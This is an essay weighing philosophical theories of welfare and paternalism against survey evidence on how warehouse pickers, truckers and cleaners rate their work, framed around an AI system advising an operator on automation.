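# Whose judgment of meaningful work should AI systems use when they optimize welfare?

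## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI systems now advise firms, governments and individuals on which work to automate. Some of that advice depends on a judgment about welfare, meaning how good or bad a job is for the person who does it. Workers and outsiders often disagree about this. Many people in trucking, cleaning and warehousing rate their jobs differently from the experts, policymakers and developers who call the work drudgery. Drudgery is the outsiders' word for repetitive, low-status work, and using it does not settle whether they are right.

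Suppose a warehouse operator asks an AI system whether to automate picking, the job of fetching ordered items from the shelves. The operator wants the system to consider both the pickers' welfare and the cost of the robots. In a survey, most of the pickers say they like their jobs, but the experts the system consults call the work mindless.

Such experts are easy to find. In the political philosophy paper *What is Meaningful Work?*, Althorpe describes an Amazon picker's job as the same sequence repeated for the entire shift: pick an item, scan it, place it in a bin. Althorpe classifies the job as drudgery and compares it to the fate of Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must roll a boulder up a mountain forever.

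The operator's request conflates three questions: what is good for a picker, who has the best evidence about that, and who is entitled to decide. Answering one doesn't settle the others. On the second question, *Measuring Workplace Wellbeing* (De Neve and Ward, 2023) proposes measuring well-being at work by asking workers how they feel, since nobody else seems better placed to judge. That reason is strong if welfare consists in how people feel, but weaker if welfare includes the state of a picker's knees in ten years, about which an occupational physician may know more than the picker.

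Being right about someone's good does not confer a right to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that a person can consistently hold a highly elitist view of what is good for people and also accept a strict ban on interfering in their lives for their own sake. The experts could be right that picking is bad for the pickers and still have no right to take it away. As owner, the operator can usually replace the pickers whatever anyone thinks about their welfare, so the pickers may be entitled to a say in how the adviser describes their interests, but not to a veto.

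The same problem arises for AI systems generally. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should build AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They ask when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for the user's longer-term good, and who has the standing to define that good: individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions. They leave both questions open.

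### Theories of welfare and the data they call for

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare, or well-being, into three kinds. All three concern what is ultimately good for a person, as distinct from what is good for other people or morally admirable.

Hedonism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. To estimate a picker's welfare over a shift, one would roughly multiply the duration of each episode by its pleasantness, counting unpleasant episodes as negative, and add up the results. A system built on this theory would need mood reports from the whole shift and from whatever the pickers would do if the robots came, such as another job or a period of unemployment. John Stuart Mill added that some pleasures are better in quality than others, and that the competent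 judges are people who have experienced both kinds. On Mill's version, the system should seek out pickers who have also done other work.

Many philosophers reject hedonism because of a thought experiment by Robert Nozick, in which a machine could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life while you believed them real. People who would refuse to plug in seem to care about what they actually do, and not only about how it feels. Desire theories account for this by holding that welfare consists in getting what you want. Someone who wants to write a great novel would not fulfill that desire on the machine.

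Desire theories are dominant today in large part because of economics. Pleasure is hard to observe and to compare between people, so economists came to treat welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from choices. A *revealed preference* is what a person's choices suggest they want. A picker who turns down better-paid work on the loading dock reveals one. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, for example in a survey. A system built on a desire theory would collect both kinds. It would have to interpret choices carefully, because staying in a job shows only that the person prefers it to the available alternatives. When there are few alternatives, the preference may be *adaptive*, meaning that the lack of options has shaped it in a way that critics think weakens the case for respecting it.

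A separate difficulty is that people may not know the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan trained as a monk from the earliest age. He is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of either life and chooses to stay, though he might have been better off leaving. A picker who has only worked in one warehouse has a milder version of the same problem. Informed-desire theories address this by counting what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. The system would therefore need to describe other jobs to the pickers, or let them try some, before asking what they want.

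Fully informed pickers might still want to pick. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. On an informed-desire theory, counting grass is the best life for her. The theory also requires that the person actually have the desire, which limits what an adviser may infer. If a picker would want to be a robot technician once fully informed, but does not want it now, giving her the post satisfies no desire of hers. Anyone who still counts it as a benefit has moved to an objective list theory and is using hypothetical desires as evidence of what is good for her.

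Objective list theories hold that some things besides pleasure and satisfied desires are good for people. Friendship and knowledge are common entries, and some lists add achievement or autonomy. A system using such a theory would audit the job by checking how many decisions a picker makes in a shift, what skills the work builds, and whether there is time to talk to anyone. The pickers' testimony would still help as evidence of these facts. Critics call these theories elitist because they imply that an item on the list benefits even people who neither enjoy nor want it. Hybrid theories partly answer this objection by holding that the item benefits a person only if the person enjoys or wants it, so the system would need both the audit and the survey.

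Laukkonen and colleagues add a fourth family, perfectionism, which holds that welfare consists in exercising human capacities well. Others treat perfectionism as one explanation of why things belong on the list. Under perfectionism, the audit for the pickers would be much the same, with more attention to skill.

These theories can disagree about a single person. Suppose a picker is bored for most of each shift, firmly wants to keep the job and learns little from it. The job is going badly for him according to hedonism and most objective lists, but well according to a simple desire theory. Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose among the theories and treat flourishing as an interaction of all of them. They may be right about flourishing, but an adviser that must recommend for or against the robots will have to give some measures more weight than others whenever they conflict.

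### Satisfaction, meaning, mood and preference

A picker who says "I like my job" could mean several things. *Job satisfaction* is a worker's overall rating of the job, including its tasks, pay, hours and treatment. De Neve and Ward describe it as a considered judgment that should change slowly and isn't tied to any particular moment. A picker may rate the job highly because the shifts fit around school hours and the supervisor is fair, while caring little for the picking itself. If robots took over the picking, the worker would quite possibly lose those shifts and that supervisor too.

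Mood is how a person feels from moment to moment. In its guidelines for national statistics offices, the OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organization, advises that questions about feelings are most accurate when they cover a short period, such as the past 24 hours. Kahneman and colleagues (2004) described an influential method of this kind in *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience*. They had 909 employed women divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each from 0 to 6. Working scored 3.62 for positive feelings, lower than all of the other 15 activities except commuting. But it scored 4.45 for feeling competent, and only two activities scored higher.

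Earlier surveys, which asked people how much they enjoyed various activities in general, had put working at one's job near the top. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that their results differ because those surveys measured general beliefs about an activity, while theirs measured how it went yesterday. They used a convenience sample of women in all sorts of jobs, two decades ago, so it provides little evidence about pickers' moods today. Women who reported time pressure at work rated their enjoyment of it at 2.88, against 3.96 for those who did not. If the pickers turn out to be miserable, the cause may be the pace, which the operator could check and change without buying robots.

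Measures of feeling may also miss some of an activity's benefits. *Accounting for the richness of daily activities* raises this objection to the diary method, using the example of playing with one's children. Meaning is an obvious candidate for such a benefit. *Meaningful work* is work that is worth doing for more than its pay, and there are two main accounts of what makes it so.

On the *subjective account*, work is meaningful if the person doing it finds it so. Most research in psychology and management takes this approach, typically by asking employees to rate how meaningful their jobs are. On the *objective account*, meaningful work must also have certain features, such as complexity, autonomy or social contribution, however the worker feels about it. Philosophers tend to favor some version of the objective account. Unruh and Littel report in *What is 'meaningful work'?* (2025) that the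 most common view among philosophers combines subjective and objective elements. Neither account is a theory of welfare, so a hedonist could accept the objective account and still hold that meaning benefits a worker only so far as it brings pleasure.

Surveys can separate some of these things. The jobs website Indeed (2025) uses the statements "I feel completely satisfied with my work", "My work has a clear sense of purpose" and "I feel happy at work, most of the time", along with a fourth about stress. The statement about purpose fits only the subjective account, since it records only the worker's own view of the work. Indeed's report recommends combining the four answers into one measure, which would be a poor guide in the warehouse because a job can score high on one statement and low on another.

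Care work is a likely example. What Works Wellbeing, a British research center, found that people in caring, leisure and other service occupations were the most likely to feel that the things they do in life are worthwhile. During the pandemic they were also the most anxious. The questions were about life as a whole, so the job may not explain either answer. Unruh and Littel discuss interviews with oil and gas employees that show the reverse pattern. One employee liked their colleagues and found the work interesting, but occasionally felt something close to "horror" at being part of the industry.

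Preference differs from satisfaction, mood and meaning in being comparative. A picker may be content and still prefer a different job, or be discontented and still prefer picking to anything else in town. Mortimer's *What Makes Work Meaningful?* cites evidence of both stated and revealed preferences. In one survey, American workers said they would give up as much as 23 percent of their future lifetime earnings, on average, for work that was always meaningful, but they did not have to give anything up to say so. Zookeepers in another study revealed their preference by sacrificing income, status and time with their families for work they saw as meaningful.

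### Paternalism, means and ends

*Paternalism* is overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. Gerald Dworkin gives a stricter definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. An act is paternalistic if it interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented to it, and the actor does it only because they believe it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote that person's interests, values or good.

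An operator who automates because robots are cheaper fails the last condition, and so is not a paternalist. An operator meets it if they automate because they believe nobody should spend a life picking, and would otherwise have kept the pickers on. Whether automation interferes with the pickers' liberty is harder to say. Dworkin discusses a father who doubts his child's financial sense and leaves the money to the child's sibling, to spend in the child's interest. The father does not seem to have interfered with the child's liberty, since the child had no legal claim to the money. A picker with no legal claim to the job is in a somewhat similar position.

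Mill rejected this sort of compulsion outright, writing that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for it (quoted in *Paternalism*, Pomona College course notes, 2012). Others allow exceptions, which depend largely on whether the interference concerns means or ends. What Dworkin calls weak paternalism permits interference when people choose means likely to defeat their own ends. A weak paternalist may, for example, make someone wear a seatbelt if that person really prefers safety to convenience. Strong paternalism permits interference with the ends themselves, as when the law makes a motorcyclist wear a helmet even though he really prefers the wind in his hair to his safety.

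Both kinds could arise among the pickers. One of them wants to be fit enough to garden when she retires, and believes years of lifting will not hurt her back. If the injury records suggest otherwise, an adviser that points this out is correcting her choice of means. Another has read the records and likes the job because it leaves his mind free to write songs. An adviser that recommends automating his work because people ought to want something more demanding is replacing his ends. Both pickers gave the same answer in the survey, so the system cannot tell the cases apart without asking them why they like the job.

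Even the correction of means has limits. Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist, in Dworkin's terms, would stop him long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. In the warehouse, a soft paternalist would show the pickers the injury records, ask them again, and accept their second answer.

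Advice can also steer people without forbidding anything. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use the term "nudging" for arranging how options appear so that people are more likely to choose what serves their own goals. They add that no arrangement is neutral, because each one makes some choices more likely than others. An AI system that reports to the operator has to put either the pickers' ratings or the experts' verdict first.

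## How satisfied people are in low-status jobs

In large surveys, most people in low-status jobs describe their work as useful, and few call themselves dissatisfied. On average they are less content than people in other jobs, though the size of the gap depends a good deal on the question. Since they don't usually report misery, the adviser lacks that reason to suspect the pickers' favorable answers.

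### Feeling useful at work

The Skills and Employment Survey 2024 covered 5,465 people aged 20 to 65 in paid work in the United Kingdom. Respondents rated how often their job gave them the feeling of a job well done, the feeling of doing useful work and a sense of belonging, on a five-point scale from "never" to "always." Zhou, Davies and colleagues report in *What Makes Work Meaningful? Findings from the Skills and Employment Survey 2024* that three-quarters felt their work was useful always or most of the time, while about 5 percent rarely or never did. A sense of belonging was less common, and 11 percent rarely or never had it.

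Zhou and colleagues averaged the three answers into an index on which a score of 4 means, roughly, that people find their work meaningful most of the time. Caring and leisure workers scored highest, at 4.1, and sales and customer service workers lowest, at 3.6. Also near the bottom were machine operatives, who in British statistics include truck drivers, and elementary workers, whose jobs need little formal training, such as cleaning and laboring. The highest and lowest scores are half a point apart on a five-point scale. Even sales staff, on average, find their work meaningful somewhere between "sometimes" and "most of the time," which is more often than a comparison to Sisyphus would suggest.

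The order does not follow status very closely either. Among industries, construction ranks near the top with health and education, while financial services ranks near the bottom with transportation, retail and hospitality. Professionals and managers score in the middle, below the skilled trades. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people find work more meaningful when it directly improves other people's health and well-being, an explanation that fits carers better than construction workers.

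Pay made little difference. Among the lowest-paid third of workers, 34 percent always had the feeling of doing useful work, compared with 28 percent of the highest-paid third. This doesn't show that low-paid workers find their jobs more meaningful, because their average on the index was slightly lower, at 3.8 against 3.9. They chose "always" more often on all three questions, so they must also have given more of the low answers. Low-paid workers seem to disagree with one another about their work more than well-paid workers do.

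Only 32 percent of the people selected for a face-to-face interview took part. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for different response rates between occupations, but this cannot correct the results if discontented cleaners were less willing to be interviewed than contented ones.

### Satisfaction with the job

When researchers ask about satisfaction with the job as a whole, the gap between low-status and other work is easier to see.

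Pew Research Center's *Blue-collar workers are less satisfied at work, less attached to their jobs* reports on an October 2024 survey of 5,273 employed American adults, 1,004 of whom Pew classed as blue-collar. Among the blue-collar workers, 43 percent were extremely or very satisfied with their jobs, compared with 53 percent of other workers. Fifteen percent were not too satisfied or not at all satisfied, compared with 10 percent of other workers. The remaining blue-collar workers, about two in five, fell in between.

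Blue-collar workers were much less likely than other workers to feel attached to their work. Fifty-four percent described it as "just a job to get you by," double the share among other workers, and only a third called it a career. But only 15 percent were dissatisfied, so at least 39 percent must regard their work as just a job without being dissatisfied with it. An outsider might therefore mistake this lack of attachment for unhappiness. People whose main interests lie outside work may want this kind of job.

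Pew's category covers anyone who does manual or physical labor in manufacturing, mining and construction, agriculture, retail and trade, hospitality and service, or transportation, which is 27 percent of the American workforce. It includes carpenters, line cooks and forklift drivers, but probably not cleaners employed by hospitals or schools. The 43 percent is therefore an average over jobs with little in common except physical effort, and the figure for pickers could be very different. Surveys of a single trade can give a closer estimate.

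Satisfaction among blue-collar workers varies with age. Of those aged 50 and over, 56 percent were highly satisfied, slightly more than the figure for other workers of all ages. Older workers were happier with their pay, which may partly explain this. Many people who disliked the work may also have left it by 50, in which case a young picker should not expect to become more satisfied with age.

Only 31 percent of blue-collar workers thought that most Americans respect the work they do, compared with 47 percent of other workers. The gap was much smaller inside the workplace, where 78 percent of blue-collar workers and 83 percent of other workers said their supervisor treats them with respect all or most of the time. The difference was about the same for respect from co-workers. This suggests that some of the low status of these jobs comes from people who don't do them, and automating the jobs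 would be a poor way to address that.

Only 24 percent of blue-collar workers said it would be easy to find another job they liked, as did 11 percent of those under 30. Pickers may be satisfied with their jobs partly because they think poorly of the alternatives, but they would face those same alternatives if robots replaced them.

Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2025) surveyed 18,429 American workers about their jobs in early 2025. It defined a "quality job" as one that met a minimum standard on at least three of five dimensions: finances, culture and safety, opportunities for growth, voice in decisions, and the structure of the work. In warehousing, 26 percent of employees had quality jobs, compared with 39 percent of all employees. Gallup published the results by industry, not occupation, so the warehousing figure combines pickers with managers and clerks.

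Warehousing came last among the 17 industries on several questions. Only 10 percent of its employees said they were living comfortably, compared with 27 percent of employees overall. Fifty-five percent agreed that they were free to decide how they do their work, compared with 71 percent overall and 63 percent in transportation. A third of warehouse employees strongly agreed that people at work treat them with respect, compared with 46 percent of all employees. The gap narrows when those who somewhat agreed are included, to 76 percent in warehousing and 83 percent overall.

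Gallup relies on workers' own answers, but its method resembles the audit that objective list theories call for. Among employees whose jobs fell short of Gallup's standard for a quality job, 23 percent still rated their job satisfaction at 8 or higher out of 10. Among those in quality jobs the share was 58 percent, so many of them rated their satisfaction below 8. An AI adviser could use such an audit to identify what is wrong with a warehouse, but it would misjudge a large minority of workers if it treated the audit as a measure of how they feel.

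### Meaning and mood during the working day

In *Finding meaning through work*, Bryce (2018) used a version of the diary method to study how work feels while people are doing it. In the American Time Use Survey of 2010, 2012 and 2013, 20,055 workers each looked back at three activities from one day and rated from 0 to 6 how meaningful each was, and how happy, tired, stressed, sad and in pain they had felt.

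Some people rate everything highly, so Bryce compared each person's rating of work with their ratings of other activities that day, then estimated how much this difference varied between occupations. If a cheerful driver and a gloomy lawyer both rate work one point less meaningful than the rest of their day, the method treats their jobs as equally meaningful. It assumes that a person's occupation does not affect how meaningful the rest of their day is. Bryce acknowledges that this may be wrong if higher pay buys better leisure.

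Across all occupations, work scored 4.42 for meaning, higher than household chores or socializing and relaxing, but lower than looking after family members or volunteering. For happiness, work scored lower than socializing or chores.

Bryce's estimate for meaning was lowest for transportation and material moving workers, a group that includes truck drivers and people who move goods by hand. It was 0.74 points higher for community and social service workers and more than 0.6 points higher for people in education and health care. Most other low-status jobs and several office jobs had estimates close to that of transportation workers. The differences between transportation workers and building cleaners, sales staff, office support staff, and business and finance workers could be due to chance.

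The order of occupations changes when the question is about mood. Compared with the rest of their day, people in legal occupations rated their work 0.62 points more meaningful than transportation workers did, but also 0.56 points less happy and 0.97 points more stressful. Managers, teachers and health care practitioners also found work more stressful than transportation workers did, while cleaners found it more tiring. A hedonist adviser with only these numbers would give legal workers priority over transportation workers.

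These comparisons are fairly rough. Only 5,298 of the 20,055 people were working during any of their three activities, so the estimate for a single occupation may rest on a few hundred people or fewer. Bryce could easily have missed a moderate difference between cleaners and accountants. The data are also more than a decade old, so they predate much of the software that now sets the pace of warehouse work.

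### Are the pointless jobs somewhere else?

The anthropologist David Graeber argued that cleaners and laborers generally do useful work. In *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), he defined a bullshit job as paid work so pointless, unnecessary or harmful that even the person doing it cannot justify it, though they have to pretend otherwise. He distinguished these from "shit jobs," which are useful but unpleasant and badly paid. He classed refuse collection and cleaning as shit jobs, and the work of corporate lawyers, marketing staff and many administrators as bullshit jobs.

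*Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2022) sets out Graeber's theory of pointless jobs in detail before testing it. Graeber first assumed that between 20 and 50 percent of jobs were pointless, and later put the share higher. He also believed the share was growing quickly, as finance came to dominate the economy and the powerful hired more retainers. He reasoned that nobody can calculate the social value of a job, so we should take workers' word for whether their jobs are useful.

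The main evidence was a YouGov poll in which 37 percent of British workers said their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world. That is a demanding standard, since someone who repairs boilers may doubt that the job meets it and still be sure that the work helps customers. The poll also fits the theory badly, because manual workers were more likely than office workers and professionals to say their jobs made no such contribution.

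Soffia and colleagues used the European Working Conditions Survey, whose 2015 round included 29,784 employees in the 28 countries then in the European Union. The survey asked how often people feel they are doing useful work, much as the British survey did. Soffia and colleagues counted a job as useless if the person answered "rarely" or "never." Only 4.8 percent gave those answers, down from more than 7 percent in 2005. In the UK and Ireland, where finance plays a larger role in the economy, the figure was 5.6 percent.

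The occupations ranked in nearly the opposite order to the one Graeber predicted. The share of workers who rarely or never felt useful was 8.1 percent among cleaners, 9.7 percent among refuse workers and others in elementary jobs, and 1.9 percent among business and administration professionals. It was highest, at 15.2 percent, among laborers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transportation, a group that probably includes most warehouse pickers. This is the best evidence in these surveys for the experts' low opinion of picking, but about 85 percent of these laborers still felt useful at least sometimes.

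*Socially Useless Jobs*, by Dur and van Lent, looks specifically at whether workers think their jobs are valuable to society. Among 100,000 workers in 47 countries, about 8 percent thought their job was socially useless, and another 17 percent were doubtful. Dur and van Lent later corrected coding errors that affect their comparison over time but not these percentages. As Soffia and colleagues point out, the study found that machine operators, assemblers, laborers and cleaners, whose jobs tend to offer little autonomy or use of skill, were more likely to feel their work was useless.

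The evidence so far is against Graeber, but Walo (2023), in *‘Bullshit’ After All?*, found some in his favor. In American data, people in the occupations Graeber had singled out, except law, were significantly more likely than others to see their jobs as socially useless. The result held after Walo accounted for other influences, such as social interaction at work and demographics. Walo told PsyPost (2023) that it was a surprise to find Graeber's occupations all together at the top of the list. The data come from a single point in time, so they cannot establish that the occupations cause this feeling.

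Part of the disagreement may come from Walo's adjustment for working conditions. Soffia and colleagues ranked occupations by the raw share of people who feel useless, which may be high among cleaners because so many of them have poor working conditions. Walo tried to isolate the effect of the occupation itself. A marketing job could add more to the feeling of uselessness than a cleaning job does, even if a larger share of cleaners feel useless.

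The wording of the question also matters. In *The Value of Meaningful Work*, Van der Meer and Wielers (2024) compared two surveys from 2015. From the European survey, they combined the feeling of doing useful work and the feeling of work well done into a measure they called purpose. From the international survey of 18,742 workers, they combined two other statements, about being able to help other people and having a job that is useful to society. The table below gives their averages next to the shares that Soffia and colleagues found. The standard deviation in brackets measures how much people in the same occupation differ.

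| Occupation | Rarely or never feel useful | Purpose, 1 to 5 (standard deviation) | Helps people and society, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health professionals | 1.0% | 4.49 (0.57) | 4.57 |
| Business and administration professionals | 1.9% | 4.30 (0.68) | 3.69 |
| General and keyboard clerks | 2.8% | 4.21 (0.75) | 3.70 |
| Drivers and mobile plant operators | 6.3% | 4.18 (0.82) | 3.78 |
| Sales workers | 7.7% | 4.05 (0.87) | 3.72 |
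| Cleaners and helpers | 8.1% | 4.15 (0.94) | 3.73 |
| Refuse and other elementary workers | 9.7% | 4.14 (0.89) | 3.76 |
| Laborers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transportation | 15.2% | 3.94 (0.96) | 3.50 |
| All workers | 4.8% | 4.25 (0.79) | 3.90 |

Business professionals score above average on doing useful work well, but well below average on helping people and society. Cleaners, drivers and refuse workers score the same as them or slightly higher on helping people and society. A marketing analyst, for example, can be useful to the firm and still wonder whether the work helps anyone else. Graeber may have been right that many office workers doubt their value to society, but he may have been wrong that cleaners and laborers don't share that doubt.

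Graeber also believed that useful jobs pay badly because they are useful. Van der Meer and Wielers found instead that average purpose rose with average pay across occupations in the European survey (a correlation of about 0.7). But when they compared individuals with similar working conditions, they found that higher earners reported somewhat less purpose. Their further tests for underpayment gave inconsistent results, and they concluded that the data do not support Graeber on this point.

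Workers can misjudge how useful their own jobs are. A refuse collector who feels useless is almost certainly wrong, as the effects of refuse strikes show. Soffia and colleagues looked at whether the way employers treat people could explain such feelings. Out of nearly 60 features of jobs, having a boss who respects you as a person was the most closely related to feeling useful, with a correlation of 0.32. Being able to apply your own ideas was almost as closely related, and having enough time to get the job done was slightly less so. The researchers argue that bad management can keep people in valuable jobs from seeing what they contribute. The relation could also run the other way, since people who have come to see their job as pointless may judge their boss more harshly.

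Walo takes a similar view. He told UZH News, the University of Zurich's news service, that bad working conditions can make work seem pointless however useful it is. So if a picker tells the adviser that the job is useless, the operator should find out how the supervisor behaves before deciding that the work is the problem. The feeling deserves attention whatever its cause, because British workers who felt useless averaged 49.3 on a standard index of psychological well-being, compared with 64.5 for those who felt useful.

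### Averages and individual workers

Among cleaners, 8.1 percent feel that their work is rarely or never useful, compared with 4.8 percent of employees overall. Cleaners are therefore about 70 percent more likely than the average employee to feel this way, but more than nine in ten of them feel useful at least sometimes. Someone who has heard only the 70 percent figure may picture a miserable workforce.

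Tenaglia (2022), in *Subjective wellbeing in different occupations in UK 2012-2022*, found that people in elementary occupations were more than twice as likely as professionals to report low life satisfaction (a score of 4 or less out of 10). This ratio alone doesn't show how common low satisfaction is. Shares of 3 and 7 percent would give the same ratio as 30 and 70 percent, but would call for very different advice. Rankings have a similar weakness, because some occupation has to come last however content everyone is.

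Fewer than half of the blue-collar workers in Pew's survey were highly satisfied, so "most are content" is true of them only if the people in the middle count as content. It is safer to say that most are not dissatisfied. People may also overstate how content they are, but this would hide a larger gap in satisfaction between low-status jobs and others only if it were more common in low-status jobs.

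The other common mistake is to judge one person's job satisfaction by the average for their occupation. *How satisfaction varies among 263 occupations* covered about 59,000 participants in the Estonian Biobank, a large health research database. Kitchen, transportation, storage and manufacturing laborers were among the least satisfied with their jobs, and religious professionals, medical professionals and authors were among the most satisfied. Yet occupation accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in job satisfaction, and the rest was between people in the same occupation.

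The researchers then controlled for demographic differences and personality, in case gloomy people tend to end up in certain jobs. The share of variation in job satisfaction that occupation explained fell only from 7 to 6 percent, while for life satisfaction it fell from 5 percent to between 1 and 2 percent. Occupational differences in life satisfaction therefore seem to reflect mainly who does the job. Differences in job satisfaction seem to come more from the job itself, or from the pay and treatment that come with it, so the storage laborers' low average is probably not due to temperament alone. The researchers still rank occupation among the strongest correlates of satisfaction, which shows how hard satisfaction is to predict.

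The standard deviations in the table show the same pattern for purpose. Cleaners average 0.34 points less than health professionals, but the standard deviation among cleaners is 0.94. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen cleaner would report more purpose than a randomly chosen health professional about 38 percent of the time. This estimate is rough because many people give the highest answer the scale allows.

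Average answers are least informative about how individual workers see their work in the jobs that outsiders call drudgery. Health professionals mostly agree that their work has purpose, while cleaners and laborers disagree much more. Part of this difference comes from the scale, since a group whose average is near the top has less room to vary. But the difference also fits the British finding that the lowest-paid workers give both the highest and the lowest answers more often.

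Much of the variation within an occupation seems to depend on things an employer can change. In the British survey, workers with strong support from their managers averaged 4.2 on the index of meaningful work, and those with little support averaged 3.4. That gap of 0.8 is larger than the gap of 0.5 between caring workers and sales staff. Workers with plenty of opportunity to use their skills averaged 4.1, and those with little averaged 3.2. The same people rated both their managers and their work, so a general good mood could explain some of these differences. Even so, an operator worried about the pickers would probably learn more by comparing shifts under different supervisors than by looking up pickers' average satisfaction.

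## What truckers, cleaners and warehouse workers like and dislike about their jobs

Job satisfaction scores reflect pay and treatment as well as tasks, so a low score does not show what a warehouse picker dislikes about the job. Studies of a single occupation can often separate the tasks from pay, hours, monitoring, injury, autonomy and respect. Most complaints in these studies are about those conditions rather than the tasks, but many of the studies asked about little besides the conditions.

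### Truckers

The United States has about 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers, according to *Trucking By the Numbers* (Wolfe, 2026). Some are employees, whom the industry calls company drivers, and others are owner-operators, who run their own trucks as independent contractors.

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research organization, surveyed 2,097 independent and company drivers in 2021. More than two-thirds were independent, so the overall results do not represent truckers in general, but each group's answers are useful separately. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ATRI* (2021) reports that about 81 percent of owner-operators on the most common pay schemes were satisfied or very satisfied with their income. Among company drivers, about 74 percent of those paid by the hour and 66 percent of those paid by the mile were.

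Owner-operators and company drivers took the job for different reasons. Owner-operators most wanted independence, control over their hours, a flexible schedule and a choice of routes. Company drivers mostly wanted security, income and benefits, and they ranked independence and choice of routes among their least important reasons. An adviser using an objective list that includes autonomy would mark down the company drivers' jobs for lacking something those drivers ranked near the bottom of their reasons for taking them.

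Seventy-three percent of the owner-operators expected their job satisfaction to fall significantly if the law reclassified them as employees. But only 20 percent of company drivers who had once been owner-operators said their satisfaction had fallen since they switched. Most of them presumably switched by choice, so their experience may not predict how drivers forced to switch would feel.

ATRI also runs an annual survey of the industry's main concerns. Only 30 percent of the roughly 4,200 respondents in 2025 were drivers, but Transport Topics' *Drivers Most Fret About Wages Not Keeping Up With Inflation* (2025) gives their ranking separately. Drivers ranked pay first, followed by truck parking, drivers with poor English, problems with freight brokers, and delays at customers' facilities. Parking is partly a safety concern. Emily Plummer, a driver for 24 years, said she could park her truck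 anywhere, "but am I safe there?"

The economy topped the overall list that year but did not make the drivers' top ten. *Diesel Prices Hijack Trucking's Worry List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that fuel prices ranked first across the industry in 2026, and that drivers again had different priorities on several issues. An adviser that relied on the overall list would learn mostly about fleets' worries.

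None of the drivers' top five concerns in 2025 was about driving. But respondents had to choose from 27 topics of interest to the industry, and a driver who finds highway driving tedious probably had no suitable option.

Workers can raise such a complaint more easily in an interview. Steve Viscelli, a sociologist and former trucker, interviewed 45 company drivers at truck stops in the fall of 2023 for the National Academies' *Long-Distance Truck Driver Interviews* (2024). He asked what makes drivers stay with a carrier or in trucking, and what causes crashes. The drivers were a convenience sample, and 70 percent had been with their current employer for a year or less, so the interviews are better evidence of what drivers complain about than of how many complain.

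Drivers often complained about waiting. One was bothered most by "somebody just wasting my time." Drivers reported about 20 hours a week of non-driving work, but only a little over a third were paid for any of it, such as time spent waiting at a customer's dock or with a broken-down truck. Even those drivers received only rare, small payments.

Another driver had twice gone 23 or 24 hours without sleep after long waits at the dock. The driver knew of a waste management company eight minutes from home that would pay $24 or $25 an hour and leave every night and weekend free. A truck driver's license would get the driver that job too, so the complaint is about long-distance trucking rather than driving a truck.

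Drivers also objected to the electronic devices that log their hours. The devices are meant to prevent fatigue by limiting the working day, but a driver who has lost hours at a warehouse may have to choose between driving tired and losing the rest of the day's pay. One driver complained of having to leave at midnight because of the log when they wanted to sleep. Monitoring and autonomy are hard to separate here because the device both records hours and restricts when a driver can work.

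More recent surveys have found similar reasons for discontent. *Driver survey reveals rising turnover risk, pay stability and more* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that 58.1 percent of drivers were looking for a new truck driving job in the spring of 2026, up from 46.8 percent a year earlier. Of those looking, 63.7 percent wanted more or better time at home, 61.6 percent wanted higher or more predictable pay, and nearly 40 percent wanted more consistent mileage. Twenty-eight percent felt disrespected at their current company.

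The two firms behind that survey help carriers recruit and retain drivers, so they benefit if carriers believe drivers are restless. In *Trucking Turnover Risk Rises With Freight Rebound* (Transport Topics, 2026), an executive at one of the firms said the total number of drivers looking for work had not necessarily increased, because there were fewer drivers overall. An analysis by Tenstreet, another recruitment company, found that drivers had been staying longer in their jobs since late 2023. Many drivers may be looking without finding anything better.

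In Bulk Transporter's *Survey* (2026), more than 1,100 drivers complained about broken promises and unclear pay. Fifty-three percent said technology made their job harder, while 47 percent said it made their job easier. Trust in management also seems to be falling at carriers with good reputations, according to *Drivers might start jumping ship as trust in carriers erodes*, which draws on 4,493 driver surveys from an annual contest for the best fleets to work for.

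### Leaving the carrier but not the trade

High turnover seems to contradict the idea that truckers don't mind driving. Large truckload carriers lost drivers at an average rate of 92.7 percent a year from 1996 to early 2023, according to the National Academies' *Driver Retention and Turnover in Long-Distance Trucking* (2024). These carriers take a full trailer directly from one customer's pickup point to its destination, and the driver then goes wherever the next load is. On its own, the turnover rate could suggest that nearly everyone who tries trucking hates it.

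Yet about 82 percent of drivers at for-hire trucking companies, which haul other firms' goods, stayed in the same occupation from one year to the next, a roughly typical rate for American workers. Many drivers who quit one carrier join another. Of the drivers Viscelli interviewed, almost two-thirds planned to stay in long-distance trucking, but only about half planned to stay with their carrier.

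The turnover rate counts departures, so it can exceed 100 percent. Suppose a carrier has 100 driving jobs. In 80 of them the same driver stays all year, while the other 20 each lose four or five drivers. About 90 drivers leave, so turnover is about 90 percent, although four-fifths of the jobs never changed hands. Truckload carriers hire many beginners, who quit more often than experienced drivers, so their departures are probably also concentrated in a minority of jobs. The long-distance truckload sector also employs only about one in five heavy-truck drivers.

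Other kinds of carrier keep their drivers much longer. Turnover averaged 11.8 percent among long-distance drivers at less-than-truckload carriers, who move combined small shipments between their company's own terminals. It averaged 15 percent in private fleets, which carry their owners' goods. These drivers also spend long days at the wheel, but they generally earn more, have more predictable schedules and get home more often. The driving itself is therefore probably not the main reason truckload drivers quit.

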